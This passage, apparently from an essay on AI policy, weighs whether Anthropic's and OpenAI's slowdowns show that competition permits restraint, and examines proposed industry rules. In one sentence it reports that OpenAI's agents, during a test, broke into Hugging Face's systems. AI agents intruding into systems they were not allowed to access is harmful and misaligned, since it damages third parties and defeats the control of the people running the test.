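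These decisions show that competition does not make restraint impossible, since both companies slowed down without a guarantee that others would too. Anthropic slowed down nine months after dropping its promise to pause, which supports Karnofsky's claim that the new policy left the company free to stop. But the slowdown doesn't show that Anthropic would pause whenever the old promise would have required it.

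These events are much weaker evidence about whether one company's restraint causes another's. OpenAI had its own incident to respond to, and both companies faced public alarm after OpenAI's agents, during a test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That shared pressure could explain why both slowed down, even if neither influenced the other. OpenAI published its own proposals for limits on AI a few hours after Amodei's second essay, but it had probably started work on them before the essay appeared. The White House accord is better evidence for Amodei's view because it recommended steps similar to one Anthropic had already taken, though a voluntary recommendation is easier to obtain than a rival's pause.

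The mechanism Amodei describes also works better for some practices than for others. A competitor can copy a safety test to attract staff and lose little. But when a company delays a model, its rivals can gain customers by not delaying theirs. Mowshowitz makes the more basic criticism that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as well as towards better safety practices. He considers the practices at Anthropic's "top" "woefully inadequate", and so doubts that running both races is worthwhile. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, and that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Those concessions make it harder to argue that a careful company must stay in front.

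Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the six-week delay. This is weak evidence against the fear that a lone pause makes it harder to raise money, because it is only a single day's share price and Karnofsky was worried about a pause of several years. Amodei still rejects a full stop. He considers it infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, but he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

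Both companies now want rules that would also bind their competitors. Amodei proposes laws that require risk assessments and outside testing, limit how fast AI systems may improve their successors, and govern the pace of the most advanced development. OpenAI proposes common standards that would require stronger safeguards each time a model passed a set level of capability, so that careful companies wouldn't fall behind. It suggests measuring capability mainly by how well a model predicts text. But InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories can't easily compare their scores on this measure, and that outsiders can't check the scores OpenAI has published. Companies would therefore still have trouble finding out whether a rival's model had passed a set level.
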